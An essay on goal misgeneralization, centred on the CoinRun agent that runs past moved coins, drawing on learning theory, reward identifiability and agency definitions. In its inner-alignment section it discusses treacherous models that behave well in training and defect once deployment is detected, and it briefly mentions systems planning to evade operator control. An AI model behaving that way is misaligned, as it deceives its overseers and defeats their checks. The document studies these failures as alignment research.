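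These learners only observe. An agent that acts on a wrong model faces another difficulty, because its actions affect the data it learns from. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) includes the example of a teacher who doesn't know that an unusually good or bad performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The teacher sees students do worse after praise and better after criticism, concludes that criticism works, and criticizes more. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) analyses the steady state of this kind of loop, in which the agent's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the data those actions produce as closely as any of its hypotheses can. The beliefs can stay wrong even if the agent never stops experimenting.

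The best general argument for the misspecification view comes from this literature. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, a learner may estimate hidden variables badly and fail to identify what causes what. A learner with a slightly wrong model of its world might thus predict the screen very well but be wrong about whether the coin or the end of the level causes the reward.

### Odds that never move

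Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about CoinRun, that reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 or that reaching the end of the level does, with prior odds of nine to one in favour of the second. In every original training level, both hypotheses predict the same reward at the same moment, so no observation changes the odds, and they are still nine to one after 100,000 levels.

A single level that distinguishes the two hypotheses changes this. Suppose both allow a 1 percent chance that the game records the reward wrongly. The agent touches a coin in the middle of a level and receives 10. That outcome has probability 0.99 if the coin gives the reward and 0.01 if reaching the end does, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the coin by 99. The learner now favours the coin by eleven to one.

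In both examples the learner's two hypotheses fit equally well on average, so in Berk's terms neither is ruled out. The penny hypotheses make different predictions about every toss and fit equally well only over the long run, whereas the reward hypotheses make the same predictions on every level.

| | Fair penny, hypotheses $1/3$ and $2/3$ | Coin always at the end, hypotheses "coin pays" and "end pays" |
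|---|---|---|
| Truth among the hypotheses | No | Yes |
| Effect of one observation on the odds | Doubles or halves them | None |
| Odds after 10,000 observations | Beyond $10^{20}$ to one about half the time, in either direction | Same as at the start |
| Misfit visible in the data | Yes, since about half the tosses are heads | No |
| What would help | A hypothesis near one half | A level with the coin moved |

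*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends generating artificial data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data, which would expose the penny learner's fault. A model that has converged on a $2/3$ chance of heads would produce about 6,700 heads in 10,000 tosses, while the real penny would have produced about 5,000. The same check detects no fault in the reward learner, because both its hypotheses reproduce the training rewards exactly.

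The check would be just as silent about a learner with no way of registering coins, unless some training levels had moved coins.

### Nearly as good as the best hypothesis available

A learner without the truth can still have a guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant describe each hypothesis as an expert, with its probability as the trust the learner places in it. If hypothesis $h$ has prior probability $\pi(h)$, the learner's overall probability for a sequence of observations $e$ is at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$, because $h$ contributes that much by itself. Taking logarithms gives

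$$-\log P(e) \;\le\; -\log h(e) + \log \frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

The left-hand side is the learner's total prediction loss, and the inequality holds for every $h$, whether or not $h$ is true. If an expert has a prior probability of one in a thousand, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about ten bits, however long the sequence.

For the penny learner the limit is one bit, since each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half. The learner stays within this limit throughout, but after 10,000 tosses it will typically have lost about 800 bits more than a forecaster who gave heads a probability of one half each time.

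The equivalent promise for a game agent compares policies by their average return $J_P$ on the training distribution $P$. Training returns a policy $\hat{\pi}$ from a class $\Pi$ such that

$$J_P(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_P(\pi) - \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the coin sits at the end of a level, 100 steps away. The coin-seeking policy and the end-seeking policy make the same moves, and with a discount of 0.999 per step each earns about 9.05. If this is the best return available, both satisfy the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0$. If the coin instead sits on a side platform 50 steps away, the coin-seeker earns about 9.51 and the end-seeker earns nothing. But this level isn't in $P$, so it doesn't affect either side of the inequality.

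So a best-in-class guarantee on training data still holds without realizability, but it does not protect against goal misgeneralization. A stronger guarantee would also cover deployment. The bound on prediction loss does this for a learner that keeps learning, because $e$ can include whatever it observes later. A Bayesian agent that ran to the end of a level where the coin had been moved and found no reward there would revise its beliefs at once. In the coin experiment, the agent's weights were already fixed when it was tested on such levels, so it could not learn from its failures.

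Good predictions also don't guarantee good actions. Demski and Garrabrant observe that AIXI's prediction loss is bounded even without realizability, but all existing proofs that it acts well assume realizability.

### Replacing one distribution with a set

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to get guarantees about actions when none of the agent's complete hypotheses is true. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and can be true of the world without describing all of it. For example, a hypothesis might fix how a door behaves and allow any distribution for the weather.

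The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. In outline, for a set of distributions $\Psi$ and a utility $U$, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in \Psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U].$$

The agent can still have a prior over many partial models and learn which of them hold up. The hope is to guarantee that if one of these models is true, and acting on it would secure a certain reward, the agent eventually does at least that well.

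Suppose the agent can pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the penny lands heads. When the Bayesian learner is nearly sure that the probability of heads is $2/3$, it expects to gain almost 7 cents per ticket but loses 10 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent could hold the single hypothesis that the probability lies somewhere between $1/3$ and $2/3$, which is true, although neither endpoint is the actual probability. In the worst case the ticket returns 33 cents on average, so the agent declines it. The same caution would make the agent decline a ticket at 45 cents, which would have earned it 5 cents on average.

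The same rule helps the coin agent much less. Suppose the set contains two hypotheses, that the reward comes from the coin and that it comes from reaching the end of the level, and the coin is on a side route, so the agent can reach only one of the two. Either choice gets a reward of 10 under one hypothesis and nothing under the other, so the worst case is zero. If the agent may randomize, its best plan is to choose each with equal probability, which raises the worst-case expected reward to 5. In the original training levels, the same moves get a reward of 10 under both hypotheses, so the agent can't learn which is true. The problem in this example is therefore incomplete data, whereas infra-Bayesianism addresses incomplete hypotheses.

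### Was the moved coin outside the prior?

The strongest way to apply the misspecification view to the coin agent is to treat the level generator as the agent's prior. Training prepares an agent for environments in proportion to how often the generator produces them. CoinRun's generator had zero probability of producing a level with a moved coin, so the agent's "prior" assigned zero probability to the deployment environment.

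A small positive probability of moved coins might not have been enough either. By the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training may fail to eliminate a policy that ignores moved coins if they are rare enough. The rarer an environment is in training, the weaker the evidence a good average return gives about performance in that environment, and if the environment has probability zero, the return gives no evidence.

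An exchange under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* centred on an argument of this kind. The post presents an imitation learner that keeps many models of the person it imitates and asks that person for help when plausible models disagree. This is meant to limit the damage from a model that has its own goals and predicts correctly until a false prediction would serve them. The post assumes realizability, meaning that the learner gives some prior weight to the true model of the person. Under that assumption, an event that would be unlikely if the person acted throughout remains provably unlikely when the imitator acts, and the requests for help become rare.

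A critic in the comments objected that nobody would train a powerful system this way, because engineers use gradient descent, which adjusts a single network step by step, and nothing ensures that the true model is among the candidates. A learning theorist replied that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian learning in some sense, and proposed a version for neural networks. Developers would train a predictor on a huge variety of synthetic environments drawn from a broad prior, rewarding it for accurate predictions and letting it abstain without penalty. If it made virtually no mistakes in training, it would be very unlikely to make them in deployment, assuming realizability.

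The critic was not much reassured by realizability. The correct model might exist somewhere in the space of possible networks, but training would return a deceptive one if that was easier to find. The critic's toy model had two agents that behave identically in training, one with the full, complicated intended objective and another that has a simpler objective and behaves well only until deployment. The theorist answered that this explains failures under distribution shift, which nobody disputed, but that the proposal involved no such shift. If the real environment is effectively another draw from the training prior, a deceptive network cannot detect that training is over.

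By then the critic held that any competitive system would be able to tell, since text from the internet would reveal the date and much else. The theorist took this as a denial of realizability, and concluded that the weak point of the original post was realizability rather than the gap between Bayesian learning and neural networks. The critic didn't see the connection, arguing that realizability meant only that the true model had a non-zero prior probability, which didn't help if another model, indistinguishable from it, had a higher one.

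The critic and the theorist meant different things by "realizability". The critic took it to mean that the true environment has any nonzero prior probability, which the theorist considered the right definition for worst-case bounds. In a Bayesian setting, the guarantees weaken as that probability shrinks, so realizability has to mean that it is large enough for one to reason as if the environment had been drawn from the prior. After the theorist explained this, the critic agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability in this stronger sense, and added that the assumption was of doubtful use in practice.

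The critic and the theorist also seem to have meant different priors. The critic's prior was over trained models and represented the inductive bias that makes some networks easier to find than others, while the theorist's was over environments. The coin agent can therefore satisfy realizability in the critic's sense but violate it in the theorist's. Suppose training finds end-seeking policies four times as often as coin-seeking ones. The intended coin-seeking policy has plenty of prior weight, but training usually finds an end-seeking policy instead because it can't distinguish the two. The prior over environments, however, gives no weight to those where the coin has been moved.

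On the theorist's definition, then, the coin failure is a case of non-realizability. But this amounts to saying that the generator never moved the coin, which is also part of the underspecification account, and the remedy is the same on both views. The views would differ if non-realizability also meant that the learner had no coin-seeking policy available, but that doesn't follow from anything about the generator. Data can't help a Bayesian learner that assigns zero prior probability to the truth, whereas a designer can change CoinRun's "prior" by editing a few lines of the level generator.

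In another discussion under the post, a commenter guessed that the prior probability of a correct model of a human being is below $2^{-10^{14}}$, which would make any bound that depends on the inverse of that number useless. Someone defending the post replied that early evidence eliminates wrong models quickly, since most of them would fail to predict even a first paragraph of text. The important quantity is then the ratio between the weight on treacherous models that still predict correctly and the weight on the true model. This is again a comparison between models that fit the same data, although the theory began with the question of whether the true model has any weight at all.

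A learner that averages over all its hypotheses makes a number of errors that grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, where $p$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. A learner that always acts on its single most probable hypothesis can make a number of errors proportional to $1/p$, because up to that many wrong hypotheses may start with more weight than the true one, and each can fail at a different time. If the true hypothesis has a weight of one in a thousand, the error bounds are on the order of ten and a thousand, respectively. If gradient descent behaves more like a search for one probable hypothesis, as the critic believed, the larger bound applies.

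Keeping several hypotheses has its own problems when none of them is true. An imitator learning to predict a woman called Sally might have one model that happens to be right about her opinions on flowers and another that is right about her opinions on butter. If Sally deals mostly with butter for a while, the flower model may fall so far behind that the imitator discards it, even if it was the only harmless one. This is a more realistic version of the penny learner's problem. A defender could reply that an intelligent system would generate a third model combining the two, but then its safety would depend on how it generates hypotheses, which the theorem does not cover.

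### Whether learning theory is the right tool

Some alignment researchers doubt that formal learning theory will explain failures like the coin agent's, mainly because theorists have been reluctant to say what they assume about the data or the world. An explanation of why networks generalize needs some such assumption, because the same network that generalizes well from correctly labelled pictures of digits can also memorize the pictures with random labels, in which case it can't generalize.

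Defenders answer that infra-Bayesianism does make such an assumption, which is that partial models can usefully describe the world. People and neural networks use fast models much smaller than the universe, which work because simple patterns hold at large scales even when the details are inaccessible. A sceptic can ask whether any world would violate this assumption, since a partial model may leave out any amount of detail. One answer is a world that does the opposite of whatever an infra-Bayesian agent expects. Another is to count a partial model as useful only if it lets the agent secure a non-trivial amount of reward, which would be impossible in many conceivable worlds.

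In one such debate, the sceptic agreed that this assumption was reasonable and that the theory might eventually help, but said existing work had made little progress on whether an agent keeps its intended goal in new situations. The defender didn't claim that an infra-Bayesian system would compete with neural networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since included learning theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project, hoping to find signs that predict failure and proofs that certain things are impossible.

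The coin agent is a hard test for this programme. A theory that explained its behaviour would have to predict which of two equally rewarded policies a network learns. A useful partial model of the original levels doesn't help with that prediction, because "the reward is at the right-hand end" is itself a useful partial model of those levels.

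## What can be identified about a reward and about an agent's goal

Identifiability theory assumes that the truth is among the candidates, whereas the theory of misspecified learners assumes it is not. The difficulty is that some false candidates, such as "reaching the end of the level is rewarded" in CoinRun's original levels, fit as well as the true one.

The coin experiment contains two problems of this kind. The learner must work out what earns reward from the rewards it receives. An observer, such as a researcher, must work out the trained agent's goal from its behaviour. The two are easy to confuse because an answer like "the end of the level" could be given to either, but they use different data, and solving one doesn't solve the other.

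### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Much of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses an agent's behavior to infer the reward function the agent is maximizing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the reasons this inference can fail.

Some failures to identify a reward come from how we write rewards down. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, changes no decision. For four states, the rewards $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, 1)$ therefore express the same preferences. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so no observed behaviour can rule it out. Amin and Singh call these failures representational unidentifiability and consider them superficial.

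Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It occurs when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. For example, suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. The only reward may be at $x$, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square, $y$, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows. Watching the agent longer in the same maze won't reveal which is true.

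Moving the maze's walls can reveal how much the agent values $y$. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that $y$ is worth something to it. In another, the agent settles for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step and stays wherever it arrives, this seven-step difference means that it values $y$ at least $0.8^7$, or about a fifth, as much as $x$.

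If experimenters could build any environment on a fixed set of states, they would need only a few to identify an agent's rewards. They would first offer the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and keep the states it chose for the next round. With 100 states, seven rounds would find the best state, and the same procedure would find the worst. They would then let the agent choose between staying in a given state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until it was indifferent. Ten such rounds, run for all the states in parallel, would determine each reward to within a thousandth of the range. Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

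A single environment is much less informative than several. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1, and the rest gave nothing. Across many single mazes and settings of a standard inference method, even the best combination got some square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If rewards can also depend on the move from one state to the next, there is a larger family of harmless changes, called potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero where the episode ends, and replace the reward $R$ with

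$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. Over an episode, each $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi$ of the next step. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and this depends on the starting state alone. Every route from that start gains or loses the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

For instance, let $\Phi$ be 1 beyond a gap in a CoinRun level and 0 elsewhere. With a discount of 0.999, the agent gains 0.999 for crossing the gap, loses 0.001 for each step on the far side, and loses 1 when the level ends. After discounting, these sum to zero. Two designers could therefore write reward functions that look quite different, yet the same behaviour would be optimal under both in every level.

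A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level aren't related in this way. If the coin sits on a side platform, replacing the coin reward with the end reward raises the return of the route to the end and lowers the return of the route to the coin.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when ambiguity matters. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that turns the true reward function $R^*$ into whatever the learner would see with unlimited data. The learner may end up with any $R'$ that would have produced the same data. The use it makes of the result is another function, $g$, such as the set of optimal policies in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

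$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

In CoinRun, confusing the coin with the end of the level passes this test if $g$ gives the optimal policies in the original levels, but fails if $g$ gives the optimal policies in levels where the coin has moved. So whether a reward is known well enough depends on where the agent will be used.

Skalse and colleagues determine exactly what several kinds of data leave ambiguous about a reward function. One kind, whole episodes with their exact returns, is close to what a reinforcement learner gets. Even the returns of every possible episode determine the reward function only up to potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions, which can take any value. If we treat the original CoinRun levels as one environment whose starting state determines the level, touching a coin halfway along a level is an unreachable transition, so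 even infinite training data would not constrain its reward.

An expert's play alone reveals even less about the reward. In places an optimal expert never visits, the reward could have almost any value that gives the expert no reason to go there.

The ambiguity can also become harmful when only the consequences of actions change. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the data reveal only that its average reward is 5. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B fit the data, and so do $-90$ and 100. If the action always leads to A in the new environment, the learner's estimate of its reward could be anything. An agent that receives each reward individually avoids this problem because it can see which outcome produced it, but it still can't observe the rewards of transitions it can't reach. Skalse and colleagues say that when the reachable states of two environments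 differ greatly, the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias.

These results assume that the learner correctly models how its data were generated. Skalse and colleagues concede that this assumption often fails in practice, since human demonstrators, for example, are rarely optimal. Identifiability theory therefore doesn't refute the misspecification view.

### How far the analogy reaches

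Langosco and colleagues draw the analogy with inverse reinforcement learning. They write that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability, when the situations that distinguish an agent's goal from the intended one appear only at test time. The two problems share this structure, and moving the coin in a level helps distinguish possible goals just as moving a wall in the maze helps distinguish possible rewards.

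In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is hidden and the data are someone's choices, whereas the coin agent receives the reward itself. Its first coin rules out a constant reward function, and the reward of 10 fixes the scale. But the agent has no reward data from situations that training left out.

Inverse reinforcement learning and the coin agent's training also produce different outputs. An inverse reinforcement learning program returns a reward function, so we can sensibly ask why it returned that one. The coin agent is model-free, meaning that training adjusts its policy directly without building a model of how the game works or what it rewards. The agent never outputs a hypothesis about the reward. Training may have produced a policy of running to the end without any step that compared "the coin is rewarded" with "reaching the end is rewarded" and rejected the first.

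A theory that fits this agent better would compare policies and leave its supposed beliefs about the reward aside.

### A lemma about indifferent training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give such a theory in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, as a step towards theorems on whether training can make AI systems answer questions honestly. Their environment is a causal model $\mathcal{M}$, a set of random variables with arrows showing which influence which. The variables include the agent's decision and a utility $U$, which serves as the training objective. A distribution $\sigma$ is one way of setting up the environment, such as "coin at the end" or "coin anywhere", and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of distributions available in training.

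In this framework, an agent maps each distribution to a policy. It is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ with respect to $U$ if its policy is optimal for $U$ under every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$.

The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between $U$ and another utility $\tilde U$ if the two have the same set of optimal policies under every $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$.

The utility $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$ if, under some distribution, every policy that maximizes $\tilde U$ has an expected score on $U$ far below the best attainable. This definition doesn't specify how far below the score must be.

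An agent's goal misgeneralizes on new distributions if the agent is robustly capable for $U$ in training, but on the new distributions it is robustly capable for some $\tilde U$ and its policies are very suboptimal for $U$. Requiring capability both in training and on the new distributions excludes agents that become incompetent when the distribution changes.

Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ with respect to $U$, and the environment is ambiguous on $\mathcal{S}$ between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$. Then, by Lemma 1, the strategy may output an agent that goal misgeneralizes on distributions outside $\mathcal{S}$.

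To prove this, suppose an agent pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly under every distribution. In training, the policies that are best for $\tilde U$ are also best for $U$, so this agent is robustly capable for $U$ on $\mathcal{S}$. Training may therefore output it, by assumption. By divergence, its policy is very bad for $U$ under some distribution. This can't be a training distribution, because the agent is optimal for $U$ on those. So the agent fails at $U$ under a distribution outside training, while still pursuing $\tilde U$ perfectly.

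In a slightly idealized version of CoinRun, suppose $U$ rewards collecting the coin and $\tilde U$ rewards reaching the end of the level. In the original levels, the agent receives both rewards together, so the same policies are optimal for both. When the coin is on a side platform, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ misses the coin.

The agent in the proof models everything about the environment correctly except the utility. Goal misgeneralization therefore doesn't require false beliefs about how the environment works, which matters for the dispute over misspecification. Even a perfect understanding of the level generator, including levels where the coin has moved, wouldn't prevent it. But the proof shows only that such a case is possible, so it isn't evidence of how the actual CoinRun network went wrong. The formal agent also takes the distribution as an input, so in effect it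 knows when the coin has moved, while the network receives only pixels.

Goal misgeneralization can occur without exact ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests, where it was rewarded only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Collecting keys and opening chests did not have exactly the same optimal policies even in training, but collecting as many keys as possible had worked well enough there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem on nearly optimal training fits this case more closely than Lemma 1 does.

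The lemma depends almost entirely on its first premise. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If training is indifferent among all capable agents, and one of them misgeneralizes, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The word "may" describes what the developers cannot rule out, not how probable it is, so it would be equally true if training produced the misgeneralizing agent once in a million runs or every time.

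The CoinRun agent failed in the same way each time, which suggests that real training is unlikely to be indifferent in any stronger sense. Developers who didn't know beforehand which policy their pipeline favoured could still truthfully have called it indifferent. Levels that distinguish between the policies would remove the lemma's ambiguity, while developers could remove the indifference by deliberately choosing an inductive bias.

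### What an observer can predict

An observer may want to predict what a trained agent will do when the coin moves. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer could infer from past behaviour, even with unlimited observations.

The paper makes the generous assumption that the agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world and makes whichever decision that model rates best. It also assumes the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the situations, the decisions and the resulting rewards. An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

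Their running example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They give two causal models that imply exactly the same training data. Suppose a second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at the high value. Under one model, treatment 1 succeeds 80 percent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20 percent. Under the other, treatment 0 succeeds 80 percent of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 40 percent. The agent could hold either model, so even an observer who had watched it forever in training couldn't predict which treatment it would choose.

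Let the preference gap be the agent's expected success with treatment 1 minus its expected success with treatment 0. The gap could in principle lie anywhere from $-1$ to 1, but the training data narrow it to between $-0.4$ and 0.8. Since that range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for when an observer can rule one out. Loosely, this is easier when the value that the intervention imposes was common in training.

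When we apply the condition to the coin example, the bound falls to $-1$, its lowest possible value, as the share of training levels with a coin halfway along falls to zero. We can then infer nothing from the original levels about what the agent will do when the coin moves, even if we assume that it wants exactly the reward it was trained on. It might head for the end of the level because it wrongly expects to be rewarded there.

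Bellot and colleagues also drop that assumption and consider an agent that has internalized some proxy for the reward. Unless the observer assumes a link between the proxy and the reward, the gap is unconstrained and the observer can infer nothing about behaviour in new environments. If we assume that the proxy registers success at least 90 percent of the time when the true measure does, the medical system's gap lies between $-0.64$ and 0.82, a slightly wider range than before.

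An observer who sees the agent run past a coin can explain this by saying either that the agent pursues reward but has a false belief about where reward comes from, or that it pursues the end of the level and has no relevant false belief. The first explanation fits better with the misspecification view, and the second with talk of a misgeneralized goal. The network runs to the end either way, so the choice between them may make no difference to its observable behaviour in these levels.

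### Telling an agent from a device

It isn't obvious that we should say such a network has a goal. Langosco and colleagues take their criterion from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. Dennett held that we can explain a system mechanically or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that we use whichever works better. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

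Orseau and colleagues describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. An observer starts with a prior over possible devices and a prior over possible goals, and asks how probable each makes the observed path $\tau$. In the notation of Langosco and colleagues,

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d),$$

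where $R$ ranges over goals, $d$ over devices, and the $\eta$ terms are the priors. If the observer initially considers agent and device equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is $p_{\rm agt}/(p_{\rm agt}+p_{\rm dev})$. A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and $p_{\rm agt}$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}$ on average over its paths there. Bayes' rule also yields a probability for each goal the agent might have.

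Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was a square to reach. They produced four kinds of path and calculated how well each description fitted. In the table, a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
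| Goal moved, shortest path to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps unless it meets the memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates the two kinds of failure as intended, because an efficient path to the wrong square looks like the work of an agent and aimless wandering doesn't.

This checks the definition but is not evidence about trained networks, because Langosco and colleagues generated the paths by rule to imitate the behaviour they had seen. They also severely limited the devices, which could sense only the kind of square directly in front of them. Such a device cannot detect its own position, so it is nearly always a poor explanation of a direct route to a distant square. Devices that could sense their position would do better. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence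 on the observer's priors, which is why they call their definition of agency relative.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable as environments get larger. They didn't attempt the calculation for CoinRun, and instead changed the game to find out what goal the agent was pursuing.

### A wall the agent could pass through

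In an ordinary CoinRun level, the final wall is at the far right, so "move right" and "move to the wall" predict the same behaviour, even when the coin is not in its usual spot. This is experimental unidentifiability again, this time as a problem for the observer. Langosco and colleagues solved it as Amin and Singh would recommend, by building levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

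An agent whose goal was to move to the wall should have stopped there, or come back after overshooting. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, the agent went through it and kept moving right. That result would be unlikely if the true rate of passing through were much below 97 percent, so "move right" clearly explains the behavior better than "move to the wall". But "get out of the level on the right-hand side" fits the 114 cases just as well as "move right", and separating the two would take yet another kind of level.

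Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with an algorithm that has two parts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current screen. The actor uses these estimates to learn. The researchers compared the critic's output on 950 images from various stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

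In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had stood in training. The agent kept walking anyway. The actor had learned what Langosco and colleagues call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy": the critic associated high value with the wall as a proxy for the coin, and the actor learned to move in one direction as a proxy for reaching the wall. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, so they learned different proxies from the same visual features.

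The critic is the part of this system that most resembles a belief about where reward comes from, if any part does. The comparison needs care because a critic estimates future reward under the current policy, not the reward function itself. Training should produce a high estimate just before the point where the agent usually receives reward. Beyond the wall, the critic was also evaluating scenes unlike any it had been trained on. Still, the critic's estimates pointed to one place while the policy kept moving the agent past it. This counts against the simple explanation that the agent inferred that reaching the end of the level gives reward and then planned accordingly.

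### A shortcut or a goal?

A sceptic may object that no goal has misgeneralized because the network never had one. On this view, the network learned a shortcut, as an image classifier might learn to recognize cows by the grass behind them. It presses right and jumps when something is in the way, without aiming at anything.

The definition doesn't require an inner aim. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves. The network only reacts to its input, yet it plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. So describing a system by a goal isn't necessarily a mistake just because the system only reacts to its input.

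The sceptic has a fair point about CoinRun. "Press right and jump over obstacles" is about as short as "get as far right as possible" and predicts nearly as much, so the coin agent is close to the thermostat. The case for a goal is stronger with the maze agent. Its mazes have only one route between any two squares, and the route to the upper right corner often leads left or down for a while, so a habit of moving in one direction would not get the agent there. "It goes to the corner" predicts the agent's turns in mazes it has never seen, and a list of reactions that did the same would be long.

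Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that serve some objective. Anyone worried about a system that plans how to evade its operators' control needs other evidence for it.

The objection also does not resolve the dispute about causes. Even if the learned behaviour is called a shortcut, the shortcut and coin-seeking earned the same reward in the original levels. The objection is a stronger challenge to accounts in which the agent weighs hypotheses about its reward. If the network learned only a habit of moving right, it had no prior over reward functions, so its behaviour cannot be explained by a prior that left out the true one.

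## Whether the network could have learned the intended goal

The network may have been unable to learn the right behaviour, even if it has no beliefs about its reward. If no setting of its weights would send the agent to a moved coin, model misspecification in the plainest sense explains the failure, and no choice of training levels would have prevented it. The most direct test is to retrain the same network on different levels.

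### The argument from retraining

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents with the same network, reward function and training algorithm, varying only how often the level generator moved the coin. The agents ran past the coin much less often at test time when even a small share of their training levels had moved coins.

Retraining produced an agent that goes for the coin, so at least one setting of the weights produces that behavior. That setting must also work well when the coin is at the end of the level, since the coin was there in nearly all the retraining levels. In the original training, it would have earned about as much reward as running to the end did. The network could have learned the intended policy, so the coin agent's failure needs some other explanation.

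Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) relied on the same fact in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* to create an expert that a misgeneralizing agent could ask for help. The expert was a second agent, trained with the same algorithm on levels with randomly placed coins, and its help consistently improved the first agent's results. The argument also applies to policies that aren't neural networks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes policies written as readable decision trees in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. A later tree solved levels where the goal and the hazards were in random places.

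Retraining shows that a network can represent the intended policy and learn it from other data, but not that the policy was easy to find from the original data. Suppose only one random initialization in ten thousand leads to coin-seeking when the coin never moves. Retraining with moved coins could still succeed every time, because ignoring the coin would then reduce reward and training would favor developing a coin detector. In the original levels, a coin detector yields no more reward than a detector for the end wall.

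The retrained policy isn't perfect either. Trinh and colleagues trained a controller to choose, at each step, between the misgeneralizing agent's move and the expert's. The combination outscored the expert alone, even on the kind of levels the expert had trained on. The expert had therefore missed some attainable reward, but the result doesn't show whether its network was too limited or its training too short. If the network was too limited, a strict statistician could call the model misspecified. But that would explain why a coin-seeking agent misses some coins, rather than why an agent ignores them.

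Training time can matter even when the network is adequate. In one of the maze games built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an agent that had neglected its rare distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training went on. The network's architecture stayed the same, so the agent can't have failed earlier because the network was unable to represent the right policy.

### What the maze network registers

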